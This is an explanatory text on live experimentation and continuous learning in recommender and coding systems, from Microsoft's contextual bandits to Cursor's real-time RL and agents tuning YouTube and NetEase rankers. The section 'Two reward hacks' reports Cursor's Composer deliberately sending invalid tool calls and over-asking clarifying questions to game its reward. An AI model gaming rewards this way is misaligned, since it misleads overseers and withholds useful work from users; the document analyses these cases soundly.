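Agarwal and colleagues built the Decision Service after they and others had run into failures with earlier contextual bandits. It repeats four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. When a reader arrives, the software usually follows the current policy but sometimes picks an article at random. It immediately records the context, the choice and the probability of that choice, then waits a fixed time for a click before adding the reward. A learning program uses the completed records to update the policy, and the website's servers download the new version. On Microsoft's news site MSN, the wait was ten minutes and a new policy arrived every five minutes.

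The wait addresses one of the failures on their list. People click quickly on clickbait, so software that learns from each click as it arrives receives those clicks first and may favour clickbait for a while. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by moving the clicks on two popular articles earlier in MSN's data. The resulting policy looked 1.3 times as good in training as in a later test. Giving every article the same ten minutes removes the head start. Clickbait can still win if it has the most clicks after ten minutes, because clicks are the reward.

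They also list failing to explore at all. MSN's previous system had no way to evaluate articles it did not pick, so it could keep repeating its mistakes.

A third failure is bad data. MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place. When they do, many systems record the editor's article with the algorithm's probability. When Agarwal and colleagues put this error into 10% of the training records, the estimate of the policy's performance was off by a factor of three. The estimate was off by a factor of 8.7 when the chosen article was accidentally included among the inputs. With correct data, the training and test estimates agreed to within 5%.

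Policies also go out of date. One trained on a single day of MSN data got 73% of the click rate of a fresh policy the next day, and 46% the day after. The last problem on the list is poor monitoring and debugging. The service records enough to reproduce any past decision exactly, including the random ones, which helped engineers find a bug in the learning software.

On MSN's home page, the algorithm chose among a few dozen articles that editors had already selected and ranked. It made a third of its choices at random. In an A/B test against the editors' order, it raised the click rate by more than 25% over two weeks in a section of the page called the Slate. The gain was 5.3% in another section, the Panel, which had ten times as much traffic. Sessions per user and session length held steady or improved. MSN made the system the default for logged-in users in early 2016.

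Complex, a smaller media site with about 35,000 events a day, used the service to recommend videos and articles. Clicks rose by more than 30% compared with its editors' choices. TrackRevenue, which chooses the pages people reach from advertisements in apps, reported an 18% rise in revenue.

The TrackRevenue result is the best evidence for the value of context, because the company's previous system was an epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored context but was otherwise similar. The gains at MSN and Complex also include the benefit of reacting to clicks within minutes, which an ordinary bandit could have provided. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues in which all users had the same preferences, a contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it avoided the poor options, but it had no advantage over the best single option.

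Microsoft later launched Personalizer, a commercial service for the same kind of problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) describes contextual bandits as a mature technique that companies can apply widely.

### How one log can test a billion policies

Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of a billion policies with 21 A/B tests rests on how slowly the error grows. Suppose an analyst uses one log of N visits to evaluate K policies by inverse propensity scoring. With probability 1 − δ, all K estimates are within roughly this distance of the truth:

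√(C ln(K/δ) / (εN))

C is a small constant, and ε is the lowest probability with which the software shows any option. As K grows, N only has to grow with the logarithm of K to keep the error the same. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, which explains the figure of 21. A second billion policies would raise the logarithm by only 0.7.

The policies can share data because each visit tests every policy that would have made the same choice. In the five-row log, visits 2 and 4 count towards any policy that shows politics to older readers, whatever it shows younger ones. In an A/B test, each visit counts towards only one policy. The logarithm appears because the chance of a badly wrong estimate falls exponentially as data accumulates. A moderate amount of extra data is therefore enough to make each bad error a billion times less likely, which offsets the added risk of making a billion estimates.

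The figure of 21 leaves out the extra data needed for exploration. If MSN had 20 articles and made a third of its choices at random, the least favoured article would appear in about 1.7% of visits. Dividing by this probability, ε, multiplies the data needed by about 60. The figure of 21 therefore shows how the data needed grows with the number of policies, but it is too low to use for planning an experiment. Another limitation is that the policies can choose only among options that the software has shown.

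### What remains to review

Reviewers of an A/B test of a new page can look at the page. MSN could deploy a new policy every five minutes, or 288 a day, each choosing articles for millions of people using about 1,000 features per article. Nobody could approve those choices one by one. MSN's reviewers approved the system as a whole after seeing its average results, which can improve even if some users are worse off.

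As with an ordinary bandit, people still supply the options and choose the reward, but they now decide whether to ship a policy or the process that produces policies. The Decision Service helps with that decision by continually estimating how simple alternatives, such as always showing the editors' first choice, would have done on the same visits. A company could return to the editors' order if the live policy did worse. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote, several customers were planning to add alerts based on these estimates.

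Operators can also check whether a policy behaves sensibly without judging each choice. Engineers at Outbrain, which places recommendations on other companies' websites, check that LinUCB gives similar contexts a similar mix of options, and that the mix for one context does not change sharply from hour to hour (Abensur, Balashov and colleagues, 2019, *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*). They also measure how often the algorithm picks the option with the highest predicted reward. After two days it usually did, which suggests that it had mostly stopped exploring. These checks can reveal erratic behaviour, but a policy that consistently optimises for a badly chosen reward would pass all of them.

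### Recent deployments

Van den Akker and colleagues report that companies more often learn policies from stored logs than let them update instantly, partly because instant updates raise safety and fairness concerns when nobody monitors them properly. Spotify uses stored logs to train a contextual bandit that, since March 2025, has decided how much of a user's home page to give to music and how much to podcasts. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before launch, the team compared policies by inverse propensity scoring with capped weights, then ran an A/B test of the new policy against a mix based on each user's previous 90 days. The share of recommendations that led to listening rose by 3.93% overall and by 36.6% for podcasts, and total listening time rose by 1.28%.

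Spotify's bandit explores in only 1.5% of cases. The team found that completely random mixes were often too far from what users wanted, so it concentrated exploration near each user's past habits. This makes exploration less annoying, but the log contains little evidence about mixes that differ greatly from those habits.

*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a test on 6 million users at the fantasy-sports company Dream11, in which the bandit chose the contests each user saw. People made the main trade-off in advance by giving revenue a weight of 1.0 in the bandit's reward, and short-term engagement and long-term retention weights of 0.5 each.

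Target, the American retailer, uses LinUCB to arrange product pages for people arriving from outside its website. Staff prepared 18 blocks of recommendations, and the algorithm picks and orders seven of them, which allows about 160 million arrangements. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an A/B test lasting almost two weeks, clicks rose by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app compared with a fixed order. The team also tracked orders, items added to carts and the share of visitors who left immediately. Daily checks of which blocks took the top position showed "Best Selling New Arrivals" appearing there less often and "Users also Viewed" more often.

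Rath and colleagues also plotted an estimate of regret, which levelled off after three days. They used a separate statistical model to predict the reward from each block, then subtracted the prediction for the chosen block from the highest prediction. If that model and LinUCB shared an error, the estimate would be low even though the page was poor.

A company can't compare policies offline using a log from LinUCB alone. LinUCB always makes the same choice for the same visitor until its next update, so every other option has a probability of zero and the log has no rewards for it. Li and colleagues could compare algorithms offline because Yahoo had set aside some page views for random choices. Without random choices, a company has to run each new policy live to find out how good it is.

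Thumbtack, a marketplace for hiring local professionals, uses a bandit to select push notifications and keeps 10% of its choices random. Hiring decisions take weeks, so the bandit needs a faster signal as its reward. Lee and colleagues found that an earlier reward, a same-day signal, probably favored the wrong messages. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert later, but the messages that produced the most signals tended to produce the fewest conversions. This can happen if keen users respond to any message while a catchy one mostly attracts people who don't intend to hire. The rank correlation across the messages was about −0.8, but this is weak evidence because there were only five messages.

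They recommend checking the direction of the reward across messages before looking at any estimated gain. Thumbtack then deployed a bandit with a reward that had passed their checks, but it produced no overall business gain. In the group of users responsible for most conversions, the five messages differed by no more than chance would explain. If the messages work equally well, no policy for choosing among them can raise conversions, and someone has to write better ones.

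## How do systems tune their own settings and retrain on live users?

The bandits described so far choose from a list of options that people prepared. Many product decisions instead involve choosing a number, such as how strongly a search page favours popular items, or how high the estimated chance that a notification is useful must be before the system sends it. Bayesian optimisation searches for good values of a few such settings by running trials and using a statistical model of the results to choose the next trial. Continuous online learning repeatedly updates a whole deployed model, which may contain billions of numbers, with data from its users.

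### Tuning one setting

Suppose the shop orders its search results by this score:

score of a product = match with the search + w × popularity

The weight w can be anything from 0 to 1. Each trial tests one value of w on 30,400 visitors, so the measured conversion rate has a standard error of about 0.125 percentage points. Trying every value in steps of 0.05 would take about 640,000 visitors, or more than five months of traffic. The team starts with three values: 0, 0.5 and 1.

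The usual statistical model for this job is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown conversion rate as a smooth curve. It assumes that similar weights produce similar rates. In a common version, the correlation between the rates at weights w and w′ is:

exp(−(w − w′)² / 2ℓ²)

The constant ℓ controls how quickly the curve can change. With ℓ at 0.3, the rates at two weights have a correlation of 0.80 if the weights are 0.2 apart, and 0.25 if they are 0.5 apart. Software usually estimates ℓ from the data. Suppose also that, before the trials, the analyst expects rates to vary around 5.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The model then gives these estimates:

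| Weight | Measured rate | Estimated rate | Standard deviation (points) | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.01% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.3 | not tried | 5.24% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 5.34% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.7 | not tried | 5.29% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.10% | 0.11 | 0 |

The estimate at 0.5 is lower than the measured rate because the model attributes part of the gain to luck. The last column determines the next trial. Let f(w) be the true rate at weight w and f* the best true rate among the weights already tried. Then:

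expected improvement at w = average of max(0, f(w) − f*)

A weight that turns out worse counts as zero, since the shop can keep the one it has. The formula therefore favours weights with a high estimate or a lot of uncertainty. The estimates at 0.3 and 0.7 are equally uncertain, but the one at 0.7 is higher because the trial at 1 went better than the trial at 0. The software tries 0.7 next.

If that trial measured 5.5%, the estimate at 0.7 would rise from 5.29% to about 5.42%. The estimate at 0.5 would also rise, from 5.34% to about 5.39%, even though no new visitor had seen that weight. DoorDash's bandit platform can't share results between nearby values this way.

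The savings grow with the number of settings. Six settings with five values each have 15,625 combinations, and Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018) notes that a single live test may take a week or longer.

### Noise and limits at Facebook

Expected improvement is easy to calculate if every trial measures the true rate exactly. An A/B test only estimates the rates, so the best true rate so far, f*, is unknown. A common shortcut is to treat the model's estimate of f* as exact. In the shop example, with weights in steps of 0.1, this shortcut would choose 0.6 instead of 0.7. It ignores that the rates at 0.5 and 0.6 are likely to be high or low together, which makes 0.6 less likely to be much better than 0.5.

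Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that the shortcut often clustered its trials and explored too little. Their own method, which they developed at Facebook, takes these steps:

1. Draw a plausible set of true values for all the configurations tried so far.
2. Find the best of them that stays within the limits on other metrics.
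3. Calculate the expected improvement of each new configuration over that one.
4. Repeat with many draws and average the results.

The method also multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the new configuration stays within the limits. Suppose the shop doesn't want more returned orders. If a weight of 0.7 has a 50% chance of meeting that limit, its expected improvement falls from 0.03 to 0.015. If a weight of 0.3 has a 95% chance, its expected improvement falls only from 0.02 to 0.019, so the method tries 0.3 next.

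Letham and colleagues used the method on a live ranking system at Facebook, tuning six settings of the indexer, which gathers content for a model to rank. They wanted to raise one metric while keeping a second above a minimum, but the two conflicted strongly. They first tested 31 configurations spread evenly over the possible values, then three that the method proposed. One of the three kept the second metric above its minimum and beat the existing settings and all 31 earlier trials. Facebook scaled the published results by the largest effect in the experiment, so outsiders can't tell how big the gain was.

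A second experiment tuned seven settings of the compiler that turns Facebook's code into machine instructions, to use less processor time without raising peak memory use. Each trial replayed recorded user traffic on test servers for several hours, so a bad setting could not disrupt anyone's visit. The first 30 trials were spread across the range of possible settings, and the method chose the next 70. The best configuration was the 83rd tried. Facebook added the results to the public version of the software.

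According to Letham and colleagues, teams in such projects often preferred to pick the winner themselves when a setting would have lasting effects, weighing the metrics, the limits and the uncertainty. Software had taken over the job of proposing the next variant, but people could still review the result before launch. Facebook (2018), which explains the method more fully, also describes plots of how the settings affect the outcome. These give reviewers more information than a single winning configuration.

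Live trials can still expose users to poor settings. Facebook later ran fewer of them by adding a simulator, according to *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019). The simulator's results were biased, but the statistical model learned from a few live tests how simulated results related to real ones. Adding the simulator improved users' experience during the search and led to better final settings.

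### LinkedIn's automatic weights

LinkedIn automated more of the process. Its feed mixed updates from a member's connections with advertisements, job recommendations and news. Separate models predicted what the member would do with each item, and the feed ranked items by a weighted sum:

score = P(viral action) + x₁ × P(engagement) + x₂ × P(job application)

A viral action was a like, comment or share. A higher x₂ moved job advertisements up the feed and probably moved down posts that people would share. Engineers used to find the weights by running several A/B tests, and had to repeat the process whenever the feed changed significantly.

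*Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Deepak Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) describes the replacement, which maximised viral actions while letting the other metrics fall by no more than 1%. It fitted a Gaussian process to each metric and chose weights by Thompson sampling. For a setting with a continuous range, this means drawing a whole plausible curve from the model and finding its peak. As before, each setting's share of the traffic matched its probability of being best.

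An hourly job collected the results and updated these probabilities. As in an A/B test, a hash of the member's identifier determined which weights each member got.

The system also tried some weights at random. In one run, it began with ten random trials and was close to settling on a peak after five more. Another random trial then revealed a better region, and the system had settled there by the thirtieth trial. Without random trials, it could easily have stopped at the poorer peak.

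LinkedIn reported that the weights its algorithm found in 36 hours performed better than the best weights engineers had found in seven days, and that the algorithm saved engineers a lot of time. But a 36-hour search can't cover both weekdays and a weekend, and people may apply for jobs at different times from when they share posts. Running the search again could correct for this.

The permitted 1% drop in job applications can add up when a company retunes often. If the company measures each drop against the latest settings instead of a fixed baseline, ten rounds of tuning could reduce applications by almost 10% without breaking the limit.

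LinkedIn extended the system to advertisements, notifications and suggested connections. For notifications, one of the settings was the score a notification had to exceed to be sent. A low threshold brings more people back to the site but results in more messages. Gupta and Ouyang (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, say the system maximised visits in which members engaged with the site, subject to a minimum number of clicks and a maximum number of notifications. They describe the system as removing the human from the loop.

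The software took over running the tests from an engineer, but people still chose engaged visits as the goal and set the limits to allow a small drop. USENIX's conference listing for the 2020 talk *Rise of the Machines* mentions a LinkedIn engineer who helped teams turn their needs into problems the software could solve.

### Tuning tools today

LinkedIn has since built a different feed ranker, described in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). Bayesian optimisation is still widely used elsewhere. *Improving search relevance of Azure Cognitive Search by Bayesian optimization* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to adjust a search service to each customer's needs. Meta, Facebook's parent company, publicly releases its Bayesian optimisation software and uses it at scale, according to *Ax* (2025). Meta (2025) lists uses including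 choosing the mix of training data for AI models, tuning servers and designing headsets.

These tools can both save and create work for reviewers. An optimiser often changes many settings at once, including some that barely affect the goal. It may even move a setting with no effect to the end of its permitted range, because the model's predictions are still uncertain there. In their paper on BONSAI, a method developed mainly at Meta, Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) point out that staff have to check every changed setting for harm that the chosen metrics don't cover.

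BONSAI starts from the configuration that an ordinary optimiser would try next. It resets one changed setting at a time to its old value, each time choosing the reset that would lose the least expected benefit. It stops when the next reset would lose more than an agreed fraction of the benefit. If an optimiser proposed eight changes and five added almost nothing, reviewers would have three left to check. Choosing each trial took about 1.5 times as long as usual, compared with 7 to 34 times for earlier methods with the same aim.

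The method counts how many settings differ from the old configuration, not how far each has moved, so one drastic change counts as simpler than three tiny ones. It also measures usefulness by the chosen goal, so a setting that raises clicks but annoys users would stay changed unless the metrics included annoyance. People still choose which settings the software may change, the range of each, the goal and the limits.

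### Models that train on live users

Engineers can tune a few weights by trial and error, but a recommendation model may hold a separate list of numbers for each user and each video, which is too many to tune that way. Traditionally, they trained such a model on stored data, tested it and then deployed it. The model gradually got worse as interests changed and new items appeared. These changes caused Microsoft's news policies to lose more than half their click rate within two days.

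Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe how ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, keeps training a recommendation model after deployment. Their system runs this loop:

1. The model recommends items, and the software records the information it used.
2. When the user clicks, likes or buys something, a program matches that action to the earlier record. It keeps records on disk because a purchase may come days later.
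3. The matched records go straight to the training servers, which update the model.
4. The training servers regularly send the new numbers to the servers that make recommendations, where they take effect immediately.

Most recommendations get no response, so the system trains on only a sample of the failures, which makes success look too common. If one view in 100 leads to a click and the system keeps every click but only a tenth of the other views, the click rate in the training data is about 9% instead of 1%. The system corrects for this when it makes predictions, in this example by dividing the predicted odds of a click by ten, which changes 1 to 9.9 back into 1 to 99.

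ByteDance's full model takes up several terabytes, too much to send every minute. But only a small share of users and items appear in a minute of data, so the system sends only the numbers that have changed for them. If 100,000 entries changed, each with 1,024 numbers, the update would be about 400 megabytes. The weights shared by all users change more slowly, and ByteDance updates them once a day, when traffic is low.

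To find out how often to synchronise the training and recommendation servers, Liu and colleagues ran a simulation on seven days of public advertising data. They trained a model on five days, then let it learn from the remaining two in chunks, always testing it on the next chunk before training on it. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ad that was clicked above one that wasn't:

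| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the benefit shrinks quickly in their results. Shortening the interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and shortening it to 30 minutes added another 0.02. They did not simulate anything shorter, although the live system updates every few minutes or less.

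In a week-long live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved each day's AUC by 14% to 18% compared with batch training. That is more than 30 times the relative gain in the simulation. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference or say how old the batch-trained model was, so we can't tell how much better minute-by-minute updates are than, say, hourly ones. AUC measures how well a model predicts clicks, which is little evidence of whether users are better off.

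The team also expected to need frequent backups of the training servers but found that daily ones caused almost no loss of quality. With 1,000 servers and a 0.01% daily chance of failure for each, one fails about every ten days. If the system has 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day of learning about roughly 15,000 of them.

With batch training, staff can compare a new model with the old one before any user sees it. They can't do this when the model's parameters change every minute, so ByteDance's engineers instead compared two ways of training in an A/B test, much as Microsoft's reviewers approved a process that produces policies. ByteDance's engineers still design the model, and they retrain it on stored data when they change the design.

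Some newer systems stay up to date without changing the model. Search Engine Land reports that LinkedIn's current architecture can update its content embeddings within minutes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a post, and a model can produce one for a new post without any change to its weights. "Real-time" recommendation can therefore mean a much smaller change than ByteDance's.

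### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Developers have recently applied continuous learning to language models. Tab, an AI model built into Cursor's code editor, suggests code as a programmer types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that Tab's training used the acceptance or rejection of each suggestion as a reward signal, with more than 400 million requests a day to learn from.

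RLinf tried to reproduce the method with a small open model. In its design, pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance, and ten seconds without a response counts as rejection. The team didn't have enough users, so another language model graded the code instead. Training raised the small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a model about 20 times its size, but programmers might not have accepted the same suggestions that the grading model scored highly.

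Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code across a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues gave the company's account in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries different actions, and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

Coding models usually train in simulated projects. A simulation can copy a computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to copy the person who gives the instructions, reads the result and asks for something else. Cursor uses its own customers instead. Each cycle has these steps:

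1. The current version of Composer, called a checkpoint, works for real users, and the software records billions of tokens (pieces of text or code) from their interactions.
2. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights in response to those rewards.
4. The new checkpoint runs through a set of evaluations, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything they measure.
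5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The speed also helps training, because each reward reflects how users responded to one version, and the next may behave differently. Training on data from older versions adds to the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them.

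Cursor reported these changes from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three metrics improved, but Cursor did not publish the original rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If users had previously kept 80% of edits and the change is relative, the new figure would be 81.8%. The first two metrics closely resemble the responses that Cursor trains on, so they show that the training improved what it was designed to improve. A measure not used in the reward, such as the number of bugs found a month later, might provide independent evidence.

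### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that has to keep code simple by some measure of complexity and learns to split it into absurdly small functions. The score improves, but the code is no easier to understand.

Any of the methods described so far can exploit a flawed reward, but the damage depends partly on what the algorithm can choose. A bandit with a poor reward can favour clickbait only if an editor has written some. A Bayesian optimiser can't leave the ranges that engineers set. Composer produces its own text and commands, so it can arrive at behaviour that nobody listed as an option. It can also exploit mistakes anywhere in the process that collects data and turns it into rewards.

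One of Composer's hacks involved invalid tool calls. The model sends a tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to send such calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail.

In a simplified example of how this could happen, a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task one time in five. A genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because Cursor threw those examples away. Training never rewards the broken call, but it makes genuine attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to 100%, broken calls become more common. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, which in this example would earn −1, worse than the average for a genuine attempt.

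The other hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to do when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, and it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask rather than edit never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise that share.

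### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but they argue that hacks are harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object if the model doesn't help. If the reward captures what users want, then raising it must produce a better model, and each attempted hack can show developers a flaw to fix.

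The weak point is the condition about the reward. Both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward didn't fully capture what users wanted. When a tool call was broken, the user could see that the task had failed, but Cursor discarded that evidence before training. When Composer asked clarifying questions, any annoyance users felt would not have changed the part of the reward that came from edits.

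The questions could even have improved one of Cursor's headline metrics, the proportion of edits that users keep. Suppose Composer edits code for 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones, for a total of 82 out of 100. If Composer instead asks questions on all the risky requests and makes no edits there, users keep 72 out of 80. The proportion kept rises from 82% to 90%, but users get ten fewer useful edits. An A/B test that reported only the proportion would show an improvement.

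Someone at Cursor caught the problem by watching a separate number, the share of responses with edits, which worked like a guardrail metric. The evaluations before deployment might have missed the change, since benchmark tasks often have clear instructions and give a model little reason to ask questions.

Live use did help, because the drop in edits occurred with real requests and would have been hard to reproduce with simulated users. The argument is right that deployment can provide evidence a benchmark lacks. But people have to collect and review that evidence, then recognise that a plausible behaviour has become too common, while customers are using the faulty version.

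Users can also miss a problem, or even like it. Someone may keep an edit that works today but contains a security flaw, and the reward will count it as a success. User approval was part of the problem when OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered people.

Cursor expects the feedback to change as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users now usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If they return only every few hours, there will be fewer responses to learn from, but each should be more informative because it will cover a finished piece of work. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each version could develop its own hacks and would have fewer users to reveal them. An average across all customers might not show that one company's model had nearly stopped editing code.

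## Which parts of the experiment can language-model agents run alone?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as reading code, querying a database or starting a training job. It can invent variants as well as choose among them. A Bayesian optimiser could find a good weight for popularity in the shop's search results, but it could not detect that many popular products are out of stock and add stock levels to the formula, as an agent could.

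In 2026, Google, Meta, NetEase and Kuaishou published accounts of agents that improve their recommendation systems this way. The companies themselves reported the results from live products.

### YouTube's two loops

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that improve the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The model learns from a reward based on recorded behaviour, such as how long people watch. Google judges the model by slower measures of long-term satisfaction, which it calls north star metrics. The agents can change the model's structure, training method or reward.

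One agent works offline, on stored data. It starts a new run every day and wakes every five minutes to continue these steps:

1. It reads a journal of earlier changes, with their offline scores and any live results.
2. It writes a small change, typically about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand.
3. It trains a model with the change, scores the model and adds the result to the journal.

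A second agent runs the live tests. Once a day it takes these steps:

1. It ranks all the candidates in the journal, using live results as well as offline scores.
2. It trains the best new candidates and assigns live traffic to them.
3. It collects the live metrics and writes them into the journal.
4. It stops the tests of candidates that have fallen out of the top group.

People supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The agent starts the live tests itself, so some users see the new version before that review.

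In one of its three roles, the offline agent rewrites the reward, which is the formula that the ranking model learns from. It queries users' records for patterns, for example whether people watch shared videos for longer, and then edits the formula. It judges a new reward by scores such as how well the model's predictions match the videos that people watched for a long time. It can't use the model's prediction error, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task, and so a smaller error, than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction.

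In one case the agent added a multiplier for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. An hour of video playing to someone asleep might then count for less than an hour someone watches. An agent now chooses the ranking model's objective, though people still choose the north star metrics.

The published guardrail is an instruction in the second agent's prompt to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. A language model will usually follow such an instruction, but the prompt can't guarantee that it will. Google may well have other controls that Wang and colleagues do not describe.

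### What YouTube gained

Wang and colleagues report nine improvements. The first seven apply to one part of YouTube and the last two to another:

| Change | Site-wide metric (95% interval) | Metric for that part of YouTube (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New training method (RMSprop) | +0.06% (+0.03 to +0.09) | +0.12% (+0.05 to +0.19) |
| Training made 4 times as fast | −0.01% (−0.05 to +0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to +0.13) |
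| Training made 2 times as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to +0.05) | +0.09% (+0.04 to +0.15) |
| Gates added to the network | +0.06% (+0.02 to +0.11) | +0.14% (+0.08 to +0.21) |
| Refinement of those gates | −0.02% (−0.05 to +0.01) | +0.12% (+0.05 to +0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (+0.02 to +0.08) | +0.17% (+0.13 to +0.22) |
| Tuning of the reward's settings | +0.05% (+0.01 to +0.08) | +0.21% (+0.13 to +0.29) |
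| New training method (FTRL) | +0.03% (+0.01 to +0.05) | +0.16% (+0.06 to +0.26) |
| New network design (Wide & Deep) | +0.08% (+0.04 to +0.13) | +1.10% (+0.98 to +1.22) |

Six of the nine site-wide intervals are entirely above zero. Two of the other three are for changes meant to speed up training, so those changes only needed to avoid doing harm. The agents took two weeks to tune the reward, which involved only four numbers. Engineers had tried for several months without finding settings that improved both metrics.

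Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' improvements with every launch on the same part of YouTube over the previous six months. On average, the agents' gains were larger than those from 64% of the manual launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the local one. An average manual launch would beat about half of the others, so the agents had a moderate advantage. The comparison may overstate this advantage because the winner's curse grows with the number of candidates tried. Wang and colleagues don't say how many manual launches there were, so we can't tell how precise the 64% and 73% are.

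The agents ran roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and they do not show how many experiments reached live users. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at zero, down from between 1 and 10 hours. That figure evidently excludes the final review, which takes more hours as the number of experiments grows. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, on top of the usual cost of training each ranking model.

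The journal mattered about as much as the choice of language model. In a test on the training method, with six runs of 70 ideas each, agents without the journal did worst, and agents with a smaller Gemini model did almost as badly. Wang and colleagues also conclude that telling the model it is an expert engineer helps, but their evidence is weak because the intervals with and without that instruction overlap almost completely.

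### Fixed code and a human launch review at NetEase

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a more restricted system for DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. The system prepares candidates for the launch review (the "LR" in the title), but people still hold the review meeting.

Several agents with different specialities propose changes without seeing one another's ideas. Other agents look for flaws in the proposals, such as needing data the app does not have. Fixed code draws up a shortlist, the agents rank it, and the code selects the top candidate if it scores well enough against the record of past trials. An agent then writes the change, and the code checks that it does not alter how the system evaluates results, so an agent can't raise its score by changing the test.

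Fixed code also trains the model, reads the results and applies this rule:

- If any guardrail metric gets worse by more than its limit, it discards the change.
- If the main score rises by at least an upper threshold, it keeps the change. The change becomes part of the working code, and later trials start from there.
- If the rise falls between a lower threshold and the upper one, it stores the change without altering the working code.
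- Otherwise, it discards the change.

The main score combines offline measures of clicks and watch time, using weights that engineers set. Engineers also choose which candidates enter A/B tests, and launch reviewers decide which of those go to all users. At YouTube, by contrast, an agent chooses which candidates enter A/B tests.

An audit of several months of logs found 1,586 completed evaluations. Nine launch reviews at NetEase also recorded gains from AutoLR's candidates, and eight of them reported a rise of 1.0% to 1.7% in the total time people spent on content. Zhang and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. They also don't say how many candidates failed in A/B tests, so the success rate is unknown. They add the nine gains up to 10.83% but warn that the sum is only descriptive. The language model cost 3 or 4 yuan per trial, not counting the computing power for training.

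### The KEEP ratchet

Zhang and colleagues call one weakness of their system, AutoLR, the KEEP ratchet. AutoLR can keep a change after a single offline run. If the change passed only by luck, the mistake stays in the working code, and AutoLR compares every later change with that code.

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate for AutoLR, that the system tries 100 changes that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. About five will pass, and the chance that none will is 0.6%. If the threshold is 0.001 and the errors follow a normal curve, the lucky changes will show an average gain of about 0.00125. Because the system discards every change that scores badly, the log will show about five improvements worth about 0.006 in total and no setbacks, even though the model is no better than when it started.

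The lucky passes can also misdirect the search. If the system keeps a lucky score as its reference, a later change with a true gain of 0.001 will appear, on average, to make things 0.00025 worse. The system will probably discard it. AutoLR also favours kinds of change that have worked before. It estimates the success rate of each kind as:

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

A kind of change with no successes in three attempts gets a score of 0.2. If the fourth attempt passed by chance, the score would rise to 0.33, and the system would be more likely to try similar changes.

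AutoLR's code included an optional noise calibration as a partial remedy. It measures how much the score varies between repeated runs and raises the threshold when the variation is large. The audit found that the calibration was switched off and that there were too few repeated runs to count how many changes the system had kept by mistake.

The system kept 3.8% of changes in one part of the app and 5.0% in the other, about 70 in all. Useless changes would pass at close to those rates in the illustration, but the comparison proves little because nobody knows AutoLR's real rate of lucky passes. The launch reviews suggest that some of its candidates did help users. But the archive doesn't link each launch to the offline trial it came from, so we can't use the launches to tell which of the 70 were real improvements.

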